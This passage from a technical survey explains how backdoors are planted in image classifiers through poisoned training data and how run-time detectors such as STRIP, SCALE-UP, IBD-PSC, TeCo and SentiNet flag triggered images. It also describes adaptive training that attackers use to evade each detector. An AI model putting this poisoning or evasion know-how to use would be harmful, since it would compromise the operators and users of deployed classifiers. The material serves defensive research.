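# Detecting backdoor-triggered images at run time: trigger inversion, tests on the model's output, and their failures on large and all-to-all triggers

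## What is a triggered image, and what must a run-time detector decide?

A backdoor attack (or trojan attack) on an image classifier plants a hidden rule in the classifier during training. The classifier still labels ordinary photographs correctly. But when a photograph carries the trigger, which is a particular pattern or transformation, the classifier gives it the target label, a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. Work on such attacks dates from 2017 and deals mostly with neural networks that sort small images into a fixed list of classes. A run-time detector defends a classifier already in service by examining each incoming image and flagging those that seem to carry a trigger.

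Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration with traffic signs in *BadNets*. They trained a sign recogniser with a backdoor, stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The recogniser labelled the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

The benchmark CIFAR-10 consists of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, numbered 0 to 9: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images. An attacker might want a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 to label every image with a white 3×3 square in the bottom right corner as "horse". The attacker copies 100 training images from each of the nine other classes, paints the square on the copies, relabels them "horse" and adds these 900 images to the training set. Training then runs as usual.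 *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly this recipe, with a random 3×3 patch instead of the white square, and gives the poisoned share as 1.8%.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors on the labelled examples. The 900 poisoned images show airplanes, cats and ships, and share only the square. The network can most easily match their "horse" labels by learning to give "horse" the highest score whenever the square appears. This adds no errors on clean images, which never contain the square. Gu and colleagues saw this effect in a network for handwritten digits, whose first layer had developed filters that responded specifically to the trigger.

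Ordinary testing does not reveal any of this. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another in the same digit experiments, using a single bright pixel as the trigger. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell, while the network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. The poisoned share can also be far smaller than 1.8%. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added 57 pictures of faces wearing a particular pair of sunglasses to a training set of about 600,000. The network then identified more than 90% of later faces with those glasses as the target person.

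The attacker may be an outside firm that trains the model, someone who uploads a finished model for others to download, or an insider who slips a few dozen images into the training data. The defender receives a model that passes its tests, but doesn't know whether it has a backdoor. If it does, the trigger may have any shape, size, colour and position.

### Three ways to assign the wrong label

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) defines the attacker's aim as follows. The network *f* should give *f*(*x*) = *y* for a clean image *x* of true class *y*, and *f*(*B*(*x*)) = *c*(*y*) for the triggered version *B*(*x*), where *c* is a rule that turns true classes into wrong labels. Attacks fall into three kinds depending on *c*, and the kind matters a great deal for detection.

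In an all-to-one attack, *c* is constant, so one trigger sends images of every class to the same target label. A source-specific attack also has one target label, but the trigger works only on images of chosen source classes. An all-to-all attack gives each source class its own target, usually the next class, so that *c*(*y*) = *y* + 1, with the last class mapped to the first. The table shows the label that an image with the white square would receive under each attack.

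| True class of the image | All-to-one | Source-specific (sources 0–6) | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 airplane | 7 horse | 7 horse | 1 automobile |
| 3 cat | 7 horse | 7 horse | 4 deer |
| 6 frog | 7 horse | 7 horse | 7 horse |
| 7 horse | 7 horse (correct) | 7 horse (correct) | 8 ship |
| 8 ship | 7 horse | 8 ship (correct) | 9 truck |
| 9 truck | 7 horse | 9 truck (correct) | 0 airplane |

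Under an all-to-one attack, the network can ignore the rest of the picture once it detects the square, but not under the other two attacks. In *Deep Learning Backdoors*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) call the source-specific kind a "partial backdoor" and point out that such a network has to respond to the features of the class and the trigger together. An all-to-all network must in effect still recognise the cat to output "deer". Networks learn this fairly easily. In Gu and colleagues' all-to-all attack on a digit classifier, the network gave the intended wrong label on more than 99% of triggered images, and its error on clean images was slightly lower than the unpoisoned network's.

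The source-specific column comes from an experiment by Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, with a different small trigger. The trigger worked on 98.2% of images from the seven source classes. It also made the model label 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks as horses, so its effect was not fully confined to the source classes. An image of a ship that carries the trigger but still gets the label "ship" does no harm, and Gao and colleagues suggest viewing such an image as clean. On that view, a detector has to find a trigger only when it works on the image that carries it.

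An attack with one trigger and many targets is easy to confuse with one that has many triggers, each with its own target. Suppose that a model labels any image with a white square "horse", any with a red square "ship" and any with a blue square "cat". In *UMD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) treat this as several all-to-one attacks in one model, and distinguish it from attacks in which a single trigger leads to different labels for different classes. Gao and colleagues built a model with ten digit-shaped triggers for ten targets. Each trigger sets the label whatever the image shows, whereas the label produced by a true all-to-all trigger depends on the image's original class. But Li, Wang and colleagues allow an "all-to-all" attack to have a separate trigger for each pair of classes, so a detector's success on "all-to-all" attacks is hard to interpret without knowing how many triggers the attack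 had.

### What makes a trigger large

The white square covers 9 of the image's 1,024 pixels (0.9%) and completely hides what is under it. A common formula for such a patch is (1 − *m*)⊙*x* + *m*⊙*p*, where *x* is the original image, *p* is the pattern, *m* is a mask that is 1 where the pattern goes and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The simplest measure of a trigger's size is its area, the share of ones in the mask, but this is often the wrong measure.

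A trigger's opacity is separate from its area. Chen and colleagues laid a semi-transparent cartoon of Hello Kitty over the entire photograph. The triggered image is α*k* + (1 − α)*x*, where *k* is the cartoon, *x* is the photograph, and α, between 0 and 1, is the cartoon's opacity. The trigger covers the whole image at any α above zero, but people hardly notice it when α is low. Li, Wang and colleagues set α to 0.15, and Gao and colleagues used a transparency of 70%, which is an α of 0.3. Chen and colleagues found that the attack succeeds more often as α rises, and noted that an attacker can poison the training set with a faint overlay and use a stronger one later.

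Ranking triggers by total pixel change gives yet another order. In one colour channel of a uniform grey image, with values of 127 on the scale from 0 to 255, the white square changes nine pixels by 128 levels each, a total of 1,152. An invisible pattern that shifts all 1,024 pixels by 2 levels totals 2,048, so it is the larger trigger by this measure. But the square is six times as large by Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, at 384 against 64. Li, Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of trigger, a faint chessboard pattern of 2/255 and a 3×3 patch. A Hello Kitty overlay at an α of 0.15 has a much larger total change than either, about 13,000 levels if the cartoon and photograph differ by 85 levels on average.

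Some triggers have no pattern to cut out. Nguyen and Tran's attack, WaNet, warps the image slightly. The attacker draws random offsets on a 4×4 grid, scales them down, interpolates them smoothly to every pixel and uses the same warp for all images. The warp only moves what is already in the picture, so a plain sky barely changes while the edge of a wing shifts. On CIFAR-10, the attack had a success rate of 99.55%, and the model's accuracy on clean images was 94.15%. In a test with human inspectors, the warped images had a fooling rate of 38.6%, compared with at most 8.7% for four earlier kinds of trigger.

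DFST, from Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, changes the style of the whole image. Its trigger is a CycleGAN, a generative network that learns to transfer the style of one set of pictures to another, here making a photograph look as though it was taken at sunset. The pixel changes differ from image to image, and Cheng and colleagues note that they can be very large by the usual measures even when the original and restyled images look alike to a person. Three backdoored CIFAR-10 networks gave the target label to between 97.8% and 98.5% of restyled images. Restyling also reduced the accuracy of networks without a backdoor, which recognised only 55% to 61% of the restyled images, against more than 91% of the originals.

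Both attacks needed extra work in training, because a network will learn a simpler cue if one is available. With plain poisoning, the warp-trained networks learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping, and the sunset-trained ones learned a purplish tint. Nguyen and Tran therefore added correctly labelled images with other, random warps. Cheng and colleagues repeatedly generated images with the simple cue, labelled them correctly and retrained the network. Both teams assume the attacker controls the whole training process, which an insider with 57 photographs does not.

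These four triggers (the patch, the full-image blend, the warp and the style change) cover most of the range that matters for detection. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also lists semantic triggers, which are natural attributes such as a pair of glasses. Semantic triggers overlap with patch triggers when the object is small.

### Judging an image, a model or a training set

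A defender can look for a backdoor in three places. Before or during training, they can search the training set for poisoned images. Before deployment, they can inspect the finished model and reject or repair it. After deployment, they can check incoming images. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 defence papers from 2018 to 2025, calls defences that work during operation "online" and the rest "offline", and notes that time often limits online defences.

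The choice depends largely on what the defender has access to. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, concentrated on finished models because organisations often obtain a model from a third party and can see little or none of its training data. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), excludes the search for poisoned data from its scope and recommends run-time filtering as one of several layers of defence. *DeBackdoor* (2025) also focuses on finished models, with one verdict per model before deployment in a safety-critical system.

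Deciding whether a model has a backdoor does not identify which incoming images carry the trigger. A run-time detector checks the images themselves but, as Cheng and colleagues object, it cannot establish anything about the model until a triggered image arrives. That image contains the real trigger, which a model inspector does not have. The detector must also judge each image individually, without waiting for a suspicious pattern to build up over many inputs.

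### What the defender has to work with

The most restricted defender sees only the label the model gives each image. *STEP* (2026), a detection method for audio models, assumes this level of access, with no confidence scores, weights or internal activations. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) also uses only the model's final decisions. Gao and colleagues' detector needs the probability that the network assigns to each class. They too call their setting "black-box", so a method described that way may not work on a service that returns only labels.

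A defender who has the model's weights can also read the activations of inner layers, or compute how a small change to any pixel would change the output. Trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for a pattern that acts as the trigger, usually relies on such computations. Output-link tests often don't need them. These tests alter an image and judge it by how strongly some of its content determines the model's output.

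Nearly every method also needs clean reference images. Abad and colleagues describe a trusted clean set as a standard assumption in the literature. The set can be small. Li, Wang and colleagues gave their defender ten images per class, or a hundred in all for CIFAR-10. The images need not come from the original training data, and *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* uses publicly available pictures. The defender normally has no known triggered images, so the threshold between suspicious and normal must be set from clean images alone.

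### How to score a detector

Two figures describe an attack when no detector is used. Clean accuracy is the share of clean images that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label, which in an all-to-all attack depends on the image's true class. If an all-to-one test includes images from the attacker's target class, a trigger that does nothing will still have a success rate of about 10% on ten equally common classes, because the model already gives those images the target label.

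The detector's true positive rate is the share of triggered images that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Some researchers, including Gao and colleagues, use terms from access control instead. Their false rejection rate is the false positive rate. Their false acceptance rate is the share of triggered images that the detector misses, so a false acceptance rate of 2% means a true positive rate of 98%.

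Setting a detector to reject fewer clean images lets more triggered ones through. Gao and colleagues tested a small square trigger on handwritten digits, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images. When they set the threshold to reject 1% of clean images (about 20), 1.85% of the triggered ones (37) got through. When they allowed 3% false rejections (about 60 clean images), only 15 triggered images got through. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* defines the goal as maximizing the sum of two shares, triggered images flagged and clean images passed. This sum counts a percentage point of missed attacks the same as a percentage point of false alarms, though an operator may care far more about one of them.

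AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, does not require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. However, it averages over thresholds nobody would use. A detector that scores half of its triggered images higher than any clean image, and ranks the other half no better than chance, has an AUROC of 0.75. So does a detector that catches nothing until it flags a quarter of all clean images and then catches everything. Only the first would be useful to an operator who can tolerate false alarms on at most 1% of clean images.

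## How does disturbing the whole image expose a trigger?

If a small patch makes a network label any picture "horse", it will usually keep doing so when the rest of the picture changes. The label of an ordinary photograph of a cat depends on the cat, so a strong enough disturbance will change the label. Tests on the model's output use this difference to detect triggered images. The simplest tests disturb the whole image, so the defender doesn't have to guess where the trigger is or what it looks like.

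### Blending the image with other pictures

STRIP, a 2019 method by Gao and colleagues, disturbs the incoming image by blending *N* copies of it, each with a different clean reference image chosen at random. Every pixel in a blend is a weighted average of the two images. The network then classifies the *N* blends.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the idea with a digit classifier whose trigger is a small square and whose target label is 7. They blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the network's labels for the blends varied. When they put the square on the same 8 and repeated the blending, the network labeled every blend 7.

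STRIP turns this into a number with Shannon entropy, a measure of how undecided an output is. If the network assigns probability *y*ᵢ to class *i*, the entropy of that output is

*H* = −Σ *y*ᵢ log₂ *y*ᵢ.

Entropy is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class, and highest when it spreads the probability evenly (3.32 bits for ten classes). With three classes, a blend of a clean image might give the output (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which has an entropy of 0.5×1 + 0.25×2 + 0.25×2 = 1.5 bits. A blend of a triggered image might give (0.99, 0.01, 0), which has an entropy of about 0.08 bits. STRIP averages the entropies of all *N* blends and flags the image if the average is at or below a threshold.

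Gao and colleagues describe this average as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula measures how uncertain the network is about each blend separately. If three blends produce the outputs (0.99, 0.01, 0), (0, 0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0, 0.99), the network has given three different labels, as it should for a clean image, yet the average entropy is only 0.08 bits and STRIP would flag the image. The method works because a network shown a mixture of a cat and a truck is usually unsure. A network that gave confident answers even to mixtures would cause false alarms.

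To set the threshold, the defender runs the test on clean images, calculates the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and assumes the scores are normally distributed. About 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. On CIFAR-10 with a small trigger, the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is 0.97 − 2.33×0.30, or about 0.27. Gao and colleagues give 0.28, and the difference is probably due to rounding. The defender can use this procedure to control how many clean images are rejected, but not to predict how many triggered images will get through.

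The normal distribution is only an approximation, since it extends below zero and entropy cannot. In the test with the square on handwritten digits, the mean entropy was 0.196 and the standard deviation 0.074, so a false positive rate of 0.05% would have needed a negative threshold, at which STRIP could never flag anything. A defender with enough clean images can avoid this problem by setting the threshold at the 1st percentile of their entropy scores.

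#### Small triggers and running time

STRIP did very well in its original tests on small triggers. Gao and colleagues used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered CIFAR-10 images, with 100 blends for each. No triggered image scored above 0.00000001 bits and no clean image scored below 0.029, so any threshold between these values would have separated the two groups perfectly. The same trigger also gave perfect separation on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The test on handwritten digits described earlier gave the weakest of these results. Gao and colleagues also show some triggered images that STRIP missed, but most of these were harmless because the network no longer gave them the target label.

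Making the small trigger fainter hardly helped the attacker. At 90% transparency the trigger still worked on 99.93% of images, but STRIP missed only 0.10% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Putting ten triggers with ten different targets into one model did not help much either, as STRIP missed at most 0.1% of triggered images for any target. Gao and colleagues also report success on a large overlay trigger, but they exclude source-specific attacks from the method's scope.

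STRIP requires *N* extra classifications per image. With a 20-layer network on traffic signs, ten blends were enough to separate clean and triggered images perfectly. Making the blends took 0.1 milliseconds and classifying them took 6.0, so STRIP added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 that an ordinary classification takes. The network can process the blends in parallel. Gao and colleagues suggest choosing *N* without triggered images, by increasing it until the standard deviation of the clean images' scores levels off.

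An attacker who knows about STRIP can train against it. Gao and colleagues tried this by blending poisoned images with clean ones, giving the blends random labels and adding them to the training set. The trigger still worked on 99.95% of images, and the scores of clean and triggered images overlapped. However, the clean images all scored above 3.0 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32, and their scores no longer followed a normal distribution. A defender who checked these scores before setting a threshold would have good reason to distrust the model.

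STRIP relies on the trigger surviving blending and determining the label whatever else is in the picture. The strength of the blend affects whether the trigger survives. *TimeGuard* (2026), a study of backdoors in time-series forecasting, tries three mixing strengths when it adapts STRIP to that setting.

### Multiplying the pixel values

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) designed *SCALE-UP* to work without the class probabilities that STRIP needs. They also wanted it to detect triggers other than fixed patches, because they considered such triggers a weak point of STRIP and other earlier detectors. The method makes five brighter copies of the image by multiplying every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 and capping the results at the maximum pixel value. The score is the share of copies that keep the original label, and a high score is suspicious. For example, if the network labels an image "horse"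 and gives four of the five copies the same label, the score is 0.8.

The idea came from an earlier finding that raising the pixel values of a trigger does not weaken it and may even strengthen it. A defender doesn't know which pixels belong to the trigger, so Guo and colleagues multiplied every pixel value in the image. As the multiplier grew, backdoored CIFAR-10 networks became less confident on average in the originally predicted label for clean images, but their average confidence stayed fairly steady for triggered ones. In a network without a backdoor, it fell for both kinds of image.

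Guo and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. They treat the network as a kernel regression, which predicts a label from a weighted average of the training labels, with more weight on images near the input. A triggered image lies close to all the poisoned training images because they contain the same pattern. If there are as many poisoned images as clean ones, the prediction is therefore the target label, and the proof extends this result to the image after multiplication.

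That is very different from the experiments, in which Guo and colleagues poisoned 5% to 10% of the training data. The proof also omits the step that caps pixel values at the maximum. The proof explains why the method might work but does not guarantee that it will.

SCALE-UP can run without any clean images. But images in some classes keep their predicted labels more readily than others when brightened, so a second version uses clean reference images to correct for this. It calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the clean images' scores in each class. Guo and colleagues give the correction as score − μ/σ, rather than the standard (score − μ)/σ, and then rebalance the two terms automatically.

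For the main tests, Guo and colleagues trained ResNets with six attacks, three that used patches and three that altered the whole image. Each attack had a success rate of at least 98%. The test sets contained clean and triggered images, plus slightly noisy copies of both. The version with 100 clean images per class averaged an AUROC of 0.933 on CIFAR-10 and 0.909 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64×64 images. The version without clean images averaged 0.928 and 0.905.

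STRIP's averages in the same tests were 0.758 and 0.745. But on an ordinary patch on CIFAR-10, STRIP scored 0.989 and SCALE-UP 0.971, so SCALE-UP's advantage came entirely from other triggers. When Guo and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise instead of multiplying the pixels, the average on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.928 to 0.724.

SCALE-UP depends on the network having learned the trigger firmly. With only 0.4% of the training data poisoned, a patch trigger fooled the network on fewer than 70% of images. SCALE-UP's AUROC was still above 0.95 on the triggered images that fooled the network, but Guo and colleagues report only that it was above 0.8 on all triggered images. They also warn that the method may fail on simple datasets such as handwritten digits and traffic signs, where a network can learn the clean images so firmly that they also keep their labels when disturbed.

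An attacker can also train the network to stop predicting the target label when a triggered image is brightened. This reduced the AUROC to 0.467, slightly worse than chance. However, small amounts of random noise disabled the resulting trigger in many images.

#### Coarse scores and lost triggers

With five multipliers, SCALE-UP's uncorrected score can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. If more than 1% of clean images score 1, any threshold low enough to flag an image will have a false positive rate above 1%.

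*IDEA* (2026) reports this problem in its adaptation of SCALE-UP to GUI agents, models that operate a computer through its graphical interface. With the threshold calibrated on 1,000 clean steps for a 1% false positive rate, SCALE-UP flagged nothing on any of the backdoored models. STRIP, calibrated the same way, detected 93.7% of the steps with a patch trigger but at most 16.9% with any other kind. These agents are very different from small image classifiers, but coarse scores would cause the same difficulty in both.

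The other problem is the limit on pixel values. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, multiplying by 5 turns every value above 51 into 255, and multiplying by 11 does the same to every value above 23. A white square on a bright background disappears because the background turns white too. A clean image made up of pure black and white doesn't change, so it keeps its label and looks suspicious. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) identified both effects in *IBD-PSC*. They also found that, on a CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor, SCALE-UP flagged 73% of clean images from the target class and 29% of other clean images.

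### Amplifying the network instead of the image

Hou and colleagues avoided the limit on pixel values by multiplying parameters inside the network, which have no maximum, instead of the image's pixels. Their method, IBD-PSC, changes the parameters of batch normalisation, a step that many image networks repeat after each layer of filters. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies them by a learned number γ and adds another learned number β. IBD-PSC multiplies both γ and β by 1.5.

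The method starts at the last layer and works backwards, amplifying one more layer at a time, until the network mislabels more than 60% of the clean reference images. It keeps that version of the network and makes four more, each with one more layer amplified than the one before. All five versions then classify the incoming image, and the method averages the probabilities they assign to the original network's label. If the average is above 0.9, the method flags the image as triggered. The defender needs the model's weights and about 100 clean images with correct labels.

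Hou and colleagues offer an explanation for why a triggered image keeps its label when most clean images lose theirs. They assume that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution inside the network, and argue that the target class of a backdoored network has the widest one. A point far enough from the centre is most likely to belong to the class with the widest distribution, so amplification pushes images towards the target label, which triggered images already have.

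Suppose, for example, that a single feature has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for "cat" images, and a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 2 for images of the target class, "horse". If a clean cat image has a value of 4, that value is over 500 times as likely under the cat distribution as under the horse distribution. Multiplying it by 1.5 three times raises it to 13.5, which is 10.5 standard deviations from the cat mean but only 8.25 from the horse mean, so "horse" becomes much more likely. The model already labels a triggered image "horse" and continues to do so after the multiplications.

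The proof assumes a very small trigger, with a Euclidean size far below 1 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The white 3×3 square described earlier has a size of about 1.5 on a grey image, even counting only one colour channel, so the proof does not strictly cover it.

The theorem also implies that amplifying any one layer enough will send every image to the target label, but Hou and colleagues found that this doesn't always happen. In a network with a patch backdoor, multiplying one layer's parameters by 10 sent every clean image to the target label, while multiplying another layer's by 100,000 sent only 29% of them there. The method therefore amplifies several layers by a small factor.

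The test results are still very good. Hou and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets on three datasets, usually with 10% of the training data poisoned. Across the seven attacks in the main comparison, the AUROC ranged from 0.972 to 1.000 on CIFAR-10, from 0.940 to 0.986 on traffic signs, and from 0.967 to 1.000 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For an ordinary patch on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 1.000, compared with 0.962 for SCALE-UP.

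Clean images of the target class could be flagged by mistake, since amplification should leave their label unchanged too, but the network became less confident about most of them. With a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC flagged 0.2% of clean target-class images and 1.9% of other clean images. With a full-image overlay as the trigger, it flagged 18% of clean target-class images.

A defender who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor also needs to know how often the detector raises false alarms on a model without one. With the threshold fixed at 0.9, the false positive rate on such models was 2% to 3% for CIFAR-10, 6% to 7% for traffic signs and about 0.3% for the ImageNet subset. Hou and colleagues attribute the higher rate on traffic signs to the simplicity of the images, and Guo and colleagues explained SCALE-UP's failures on traffic signs the same way.

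Hou and colleagues tested an attacker who trains the network to label clean images correctly even after amplification. With a patch trigger, the AUROC stayed at 0.986 or above. The attacker had trained against the amplification of particular layers, but the selection procedure then amplified earlier ones as well, going back 15 layers instead of 10. An attacker who also trained against the amplification of those earlier layers might do better.

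*TED++* (2025) ranks IBD-PSC among the most effective detectors of triggered inputs. Researchers have since extended scaling to other kinds of model. *TimeGuard* applies it to forecasting networks, some of which use a different kind of normalisation. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) looks for triggers in the prompts of text-to-image models by scaling cross-attention, which connects the words of a prompt to parts of the picture. It flags a prompt when the model's response to scaling differs too much from its usual response to clean prompts, even if that response is not unusually stable.

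### Comparing different kinds of damage

The three classifier tests above treat stability as suspicious, while TeCo looks for uneven stability. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*. It addresses the same weaknesses in STRIP as SCALE-UP, which was published the same year. TeCo needs only the model's predicted label for each image and no clean images.

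TeCo degrades an image in 15 standard ways, including random noise, blur, fog, contrast changes and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. For each type of damage, it raises the severity until the model's label changes and records that level, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 recorded levels.

Under five types of damage, a clean image might lose its label at levels 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4, which have a standard deviation of 0.49. A triggered image might lose its label at level 1 under two types of damage and keep it throughout under the other three. Its levels would be 1, 1, 6, 6 and 6, with a standard deviation of 2.45. Liu and colleagues suggest a threshold of 1 for defenders who have no clean images to set one with.

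TeCo therefore assumes that a trigger withstands some kinds of corruption but not others, while ordinary content withstands most kinds about equally well. Liu and colleagues leave a formal theory to future work, but they suggest this is probably because triggers are simple. Some corruptions alter texture and others alter structure, and a simple pattern may depend heavily on one of these, whereas a photograph of a cat contains plenty of both.

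TeCo's formula means it cannot detect a trigger that survives every corruption. If the label never changes, all 15 levels are 6, the standard deviation is zero and the image looks clean. STRIP and SCALE-UP would flag an equally stable response to their own disturbances as highly suspicious.

Liu and colleagues tested TeCo on seven attacks and five datasets, with two network designs for each dataset and 10% of the training data poisoned. The average AUROC was 0.943. For patches on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.911 with a convolutional network but only 0.682 with MobileViT, a small network that also uses the transformer design. On 224×224 images, where the patches covered 0.1% to 0.9% of the picture, the AUROC was at least 0.978.

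Detection required several types of corruption. Liu and colleagues divided the 15 corruptions into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), and no group used alone had an average AUROC above 0.78.

For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, TeCo caught 97% of triggered images on average, but despite its high AUROC it also flagged 12% of clean ones. Liu and colleagues got these results by using the triggered images to choose the best threshold for each attack. With the fixed threshold of 1, TeCo correctly identified about 79% of images as clean or triggered across all the datasets. Estimating the threshold from ten clean images raised this to about 90%, so clean images help even though TeCo can run without them. TeCo is also slow, because one incoming image can require up to 75 additional classifications.

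Liu and colleagues also trained networks to respond to damage in the same way whether or not the trigger was present. When the trigger was a patch, this lowered TeCo's AUROC from 0.911 to between 0.58 and 0.67, but it also cut the attack's success rate from 95% to between 30% and 74%. The training worked much better with an invisible trigger that differs from image to image. In the most successful version, TeCo's AUROC on CIFAR-10 dropped from 0.868 to 0.591, while the trigger still worked on 92% of images and the network's clean accuracy fell only from 93% to 90%. The same training did not defeat TeCo on traffic signs or on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, where the AUROC stayed at about 0.91.

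## How does moving or replacing part of an image expose a trigger?

Disturbing the whole image can show that a label is unusually stable, but not which part of the image makes it so. If the trigger occupies one small area, like the white 3×3 square, a defender can test areas separately. The defender can copy a region onto other images to see whether it is enough to produce the label, and remove it from the incoming image to see whether the label depends on it. A small trigger usually meets both conditions, but ordinary objects sometimes do too, which causes false alarms.

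### Pasting the influential region onto clean images

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses the copying test to look for any small object that makes a network give a chosen label on almost any picture. These objects include backdoor triggers and adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that fool a network with no backdoor.

SentiNet first looks for the influential region with Grad-CAM, a technique that makes a heat map of the areas that favour a given class. The last layers of a convolutional network produce a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, and each map *A*ₖ responds to one kind of visual feature. Grad-CAM calculates how much the class score would rise if the values in a map rose, and averages this over the map to get a weight αₖ. The heat map is

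*L* = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ).

SentiNet keeps every point in the heat map whose value is above 15% of the map's maximum. This region may include part of an ordinary object as well as the trigger. In a face-recognition network, for example, the heat map covered both the trigger and the face. SentiNet therefore also cuts the image into segments, classifies each one, and takes the two most confident labels other than the original. It makes a heat map for each of these labels and subtracts the overlap from the suspicious region. It then tests the original region and the reduced versions.

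SentiNet pastes the region onto 100 clean images and counts how many receive the incoming image's label. A large region can change many labels just by covering the original content. SentiNet therefore repeats the test with an inert pattern, usually random noise, in place of the region's content, and records the network's average confidence. Confidence stays high when the noise covers a small area but falls when the area is large enough to hide the objects in the images.

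The table applies this to a CIFAR-10 network with the white-square backdoor, using ten clean images from each class. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Incoming image and its label | Region | Clean images that take the label | Average confidence with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with white square, "horse" | 3×3 | 99 of 100 | 0.95 |
| Cat that fills the frame, "cat" | 20×20 | 70 of 100 | 0.40 |
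| Small airplane in a plain sky, "airplane" | 6×6 | 12 of 100 | 0.93 |
| Small airplane with a very distinctive shape, "airplane" | 6×6 | 60 of 100 | 0.93 |

SentiNet's count includes clean images that already had the label, so a region with no effect would score about 10. The white square scores high in both columns. The large cat changes many labels, but the low confidence with noise shows that it does so partly by covering other objects. The first airplane decides the label of its own picture, which contains no other object, but has little effect when pasted next to a truck or a dog. The network weights the second airplane's features so heavily that they override most other objects. Its scores resemble a trigger's, so SentiNet might well flag it.

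SentiNet separates normal from suspicious scores by plotting the two scores of each clean example as a point. It divides one axis into intervals, takes the highest clean point in each, and fits a curve through these points. It then flags an incoming image if its point lies too far beyond the curve, using the clean points that fall outside the curve to set the permitted distance.

A square trigger fooled the face-recognition network on 368 of 400 photographs, and Chou and colleagues detected 365 of these. With random noise as the inert pattern, they wrongly flagged one of 400 clean photographs.

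The results were much weaker on a road-sign network from Gu and colleagues, whose backdoor made it label a stop sign with a yellow flower as a warning sign. SentiNet caught 114 of the 134 images that fooled the network (85.0%), but it also flagged 19 of 145 clean stop signs (13.1%), which would make it hard to use in a car. Chou and colleagues suggest that the heat maps were too coarse. This network's maps came from a 12×12 grid, compared with 16×16 for the face network, so the regions probably included parts of the sign unrelated to the trigger.

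*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) applied SentiNet to poisoned training sets, with the false positive rate fixed at 5%. SentiNet caught every image with a BadNets patch on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but missed nearly all full-image blends and warps on CIFAR-10. It also relies on the trigger working when pasted onto other images. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) found that SentiNet failed against a source-specific attack, in which the trigger does not override the content of every image.

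Speed is another weakness. Chou and colleagues put the added delay at about 2.5 seconds per image: 2 seconds to cut the image into segments, 0.4 to run Grad-CAM and 0.1 to classify the pasted images. The 0.1 seconds is an estimate for a more efficient implementation; their own took about 2.5 seconds for that step, which would bring the total to nearly 5 seconds. They consider the method acceptable for face recognition but possibly too slow for autonomous driving.

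An attacker who knows about SentiNet could try to keep the trigger out of the heat map. Chou and colleagues optimised adversarial patches both to fool an image network and to minimise their own heat maps. Even with the best balance between the two aims, only about 10% of attempts achieved both. The attacker in this experiment could change only the patch, but someone who plants a backdoor can also change the network, which gives them more ways to make the trigger work without appearing in the heat map.

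Such an attacker could also train the network to respond abnormally to the inert pattern. The defender can counter this by choosing the pattern after receiving the network. On the face network, a checkerboard worked about as well as random noise, with the same detection rate and one more false alarm.

### Exchanging the centres of images

SentiNet needs the network's inner layers to calculate a heat map. In *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) assume that the defender sees only labels. They exchange central rectangles between the incoming image and 30 clean reference images, in both directions, without trying to locate the influential region. The rectangles come in 16 sizes, from 10% to 90% of the image's height and width.

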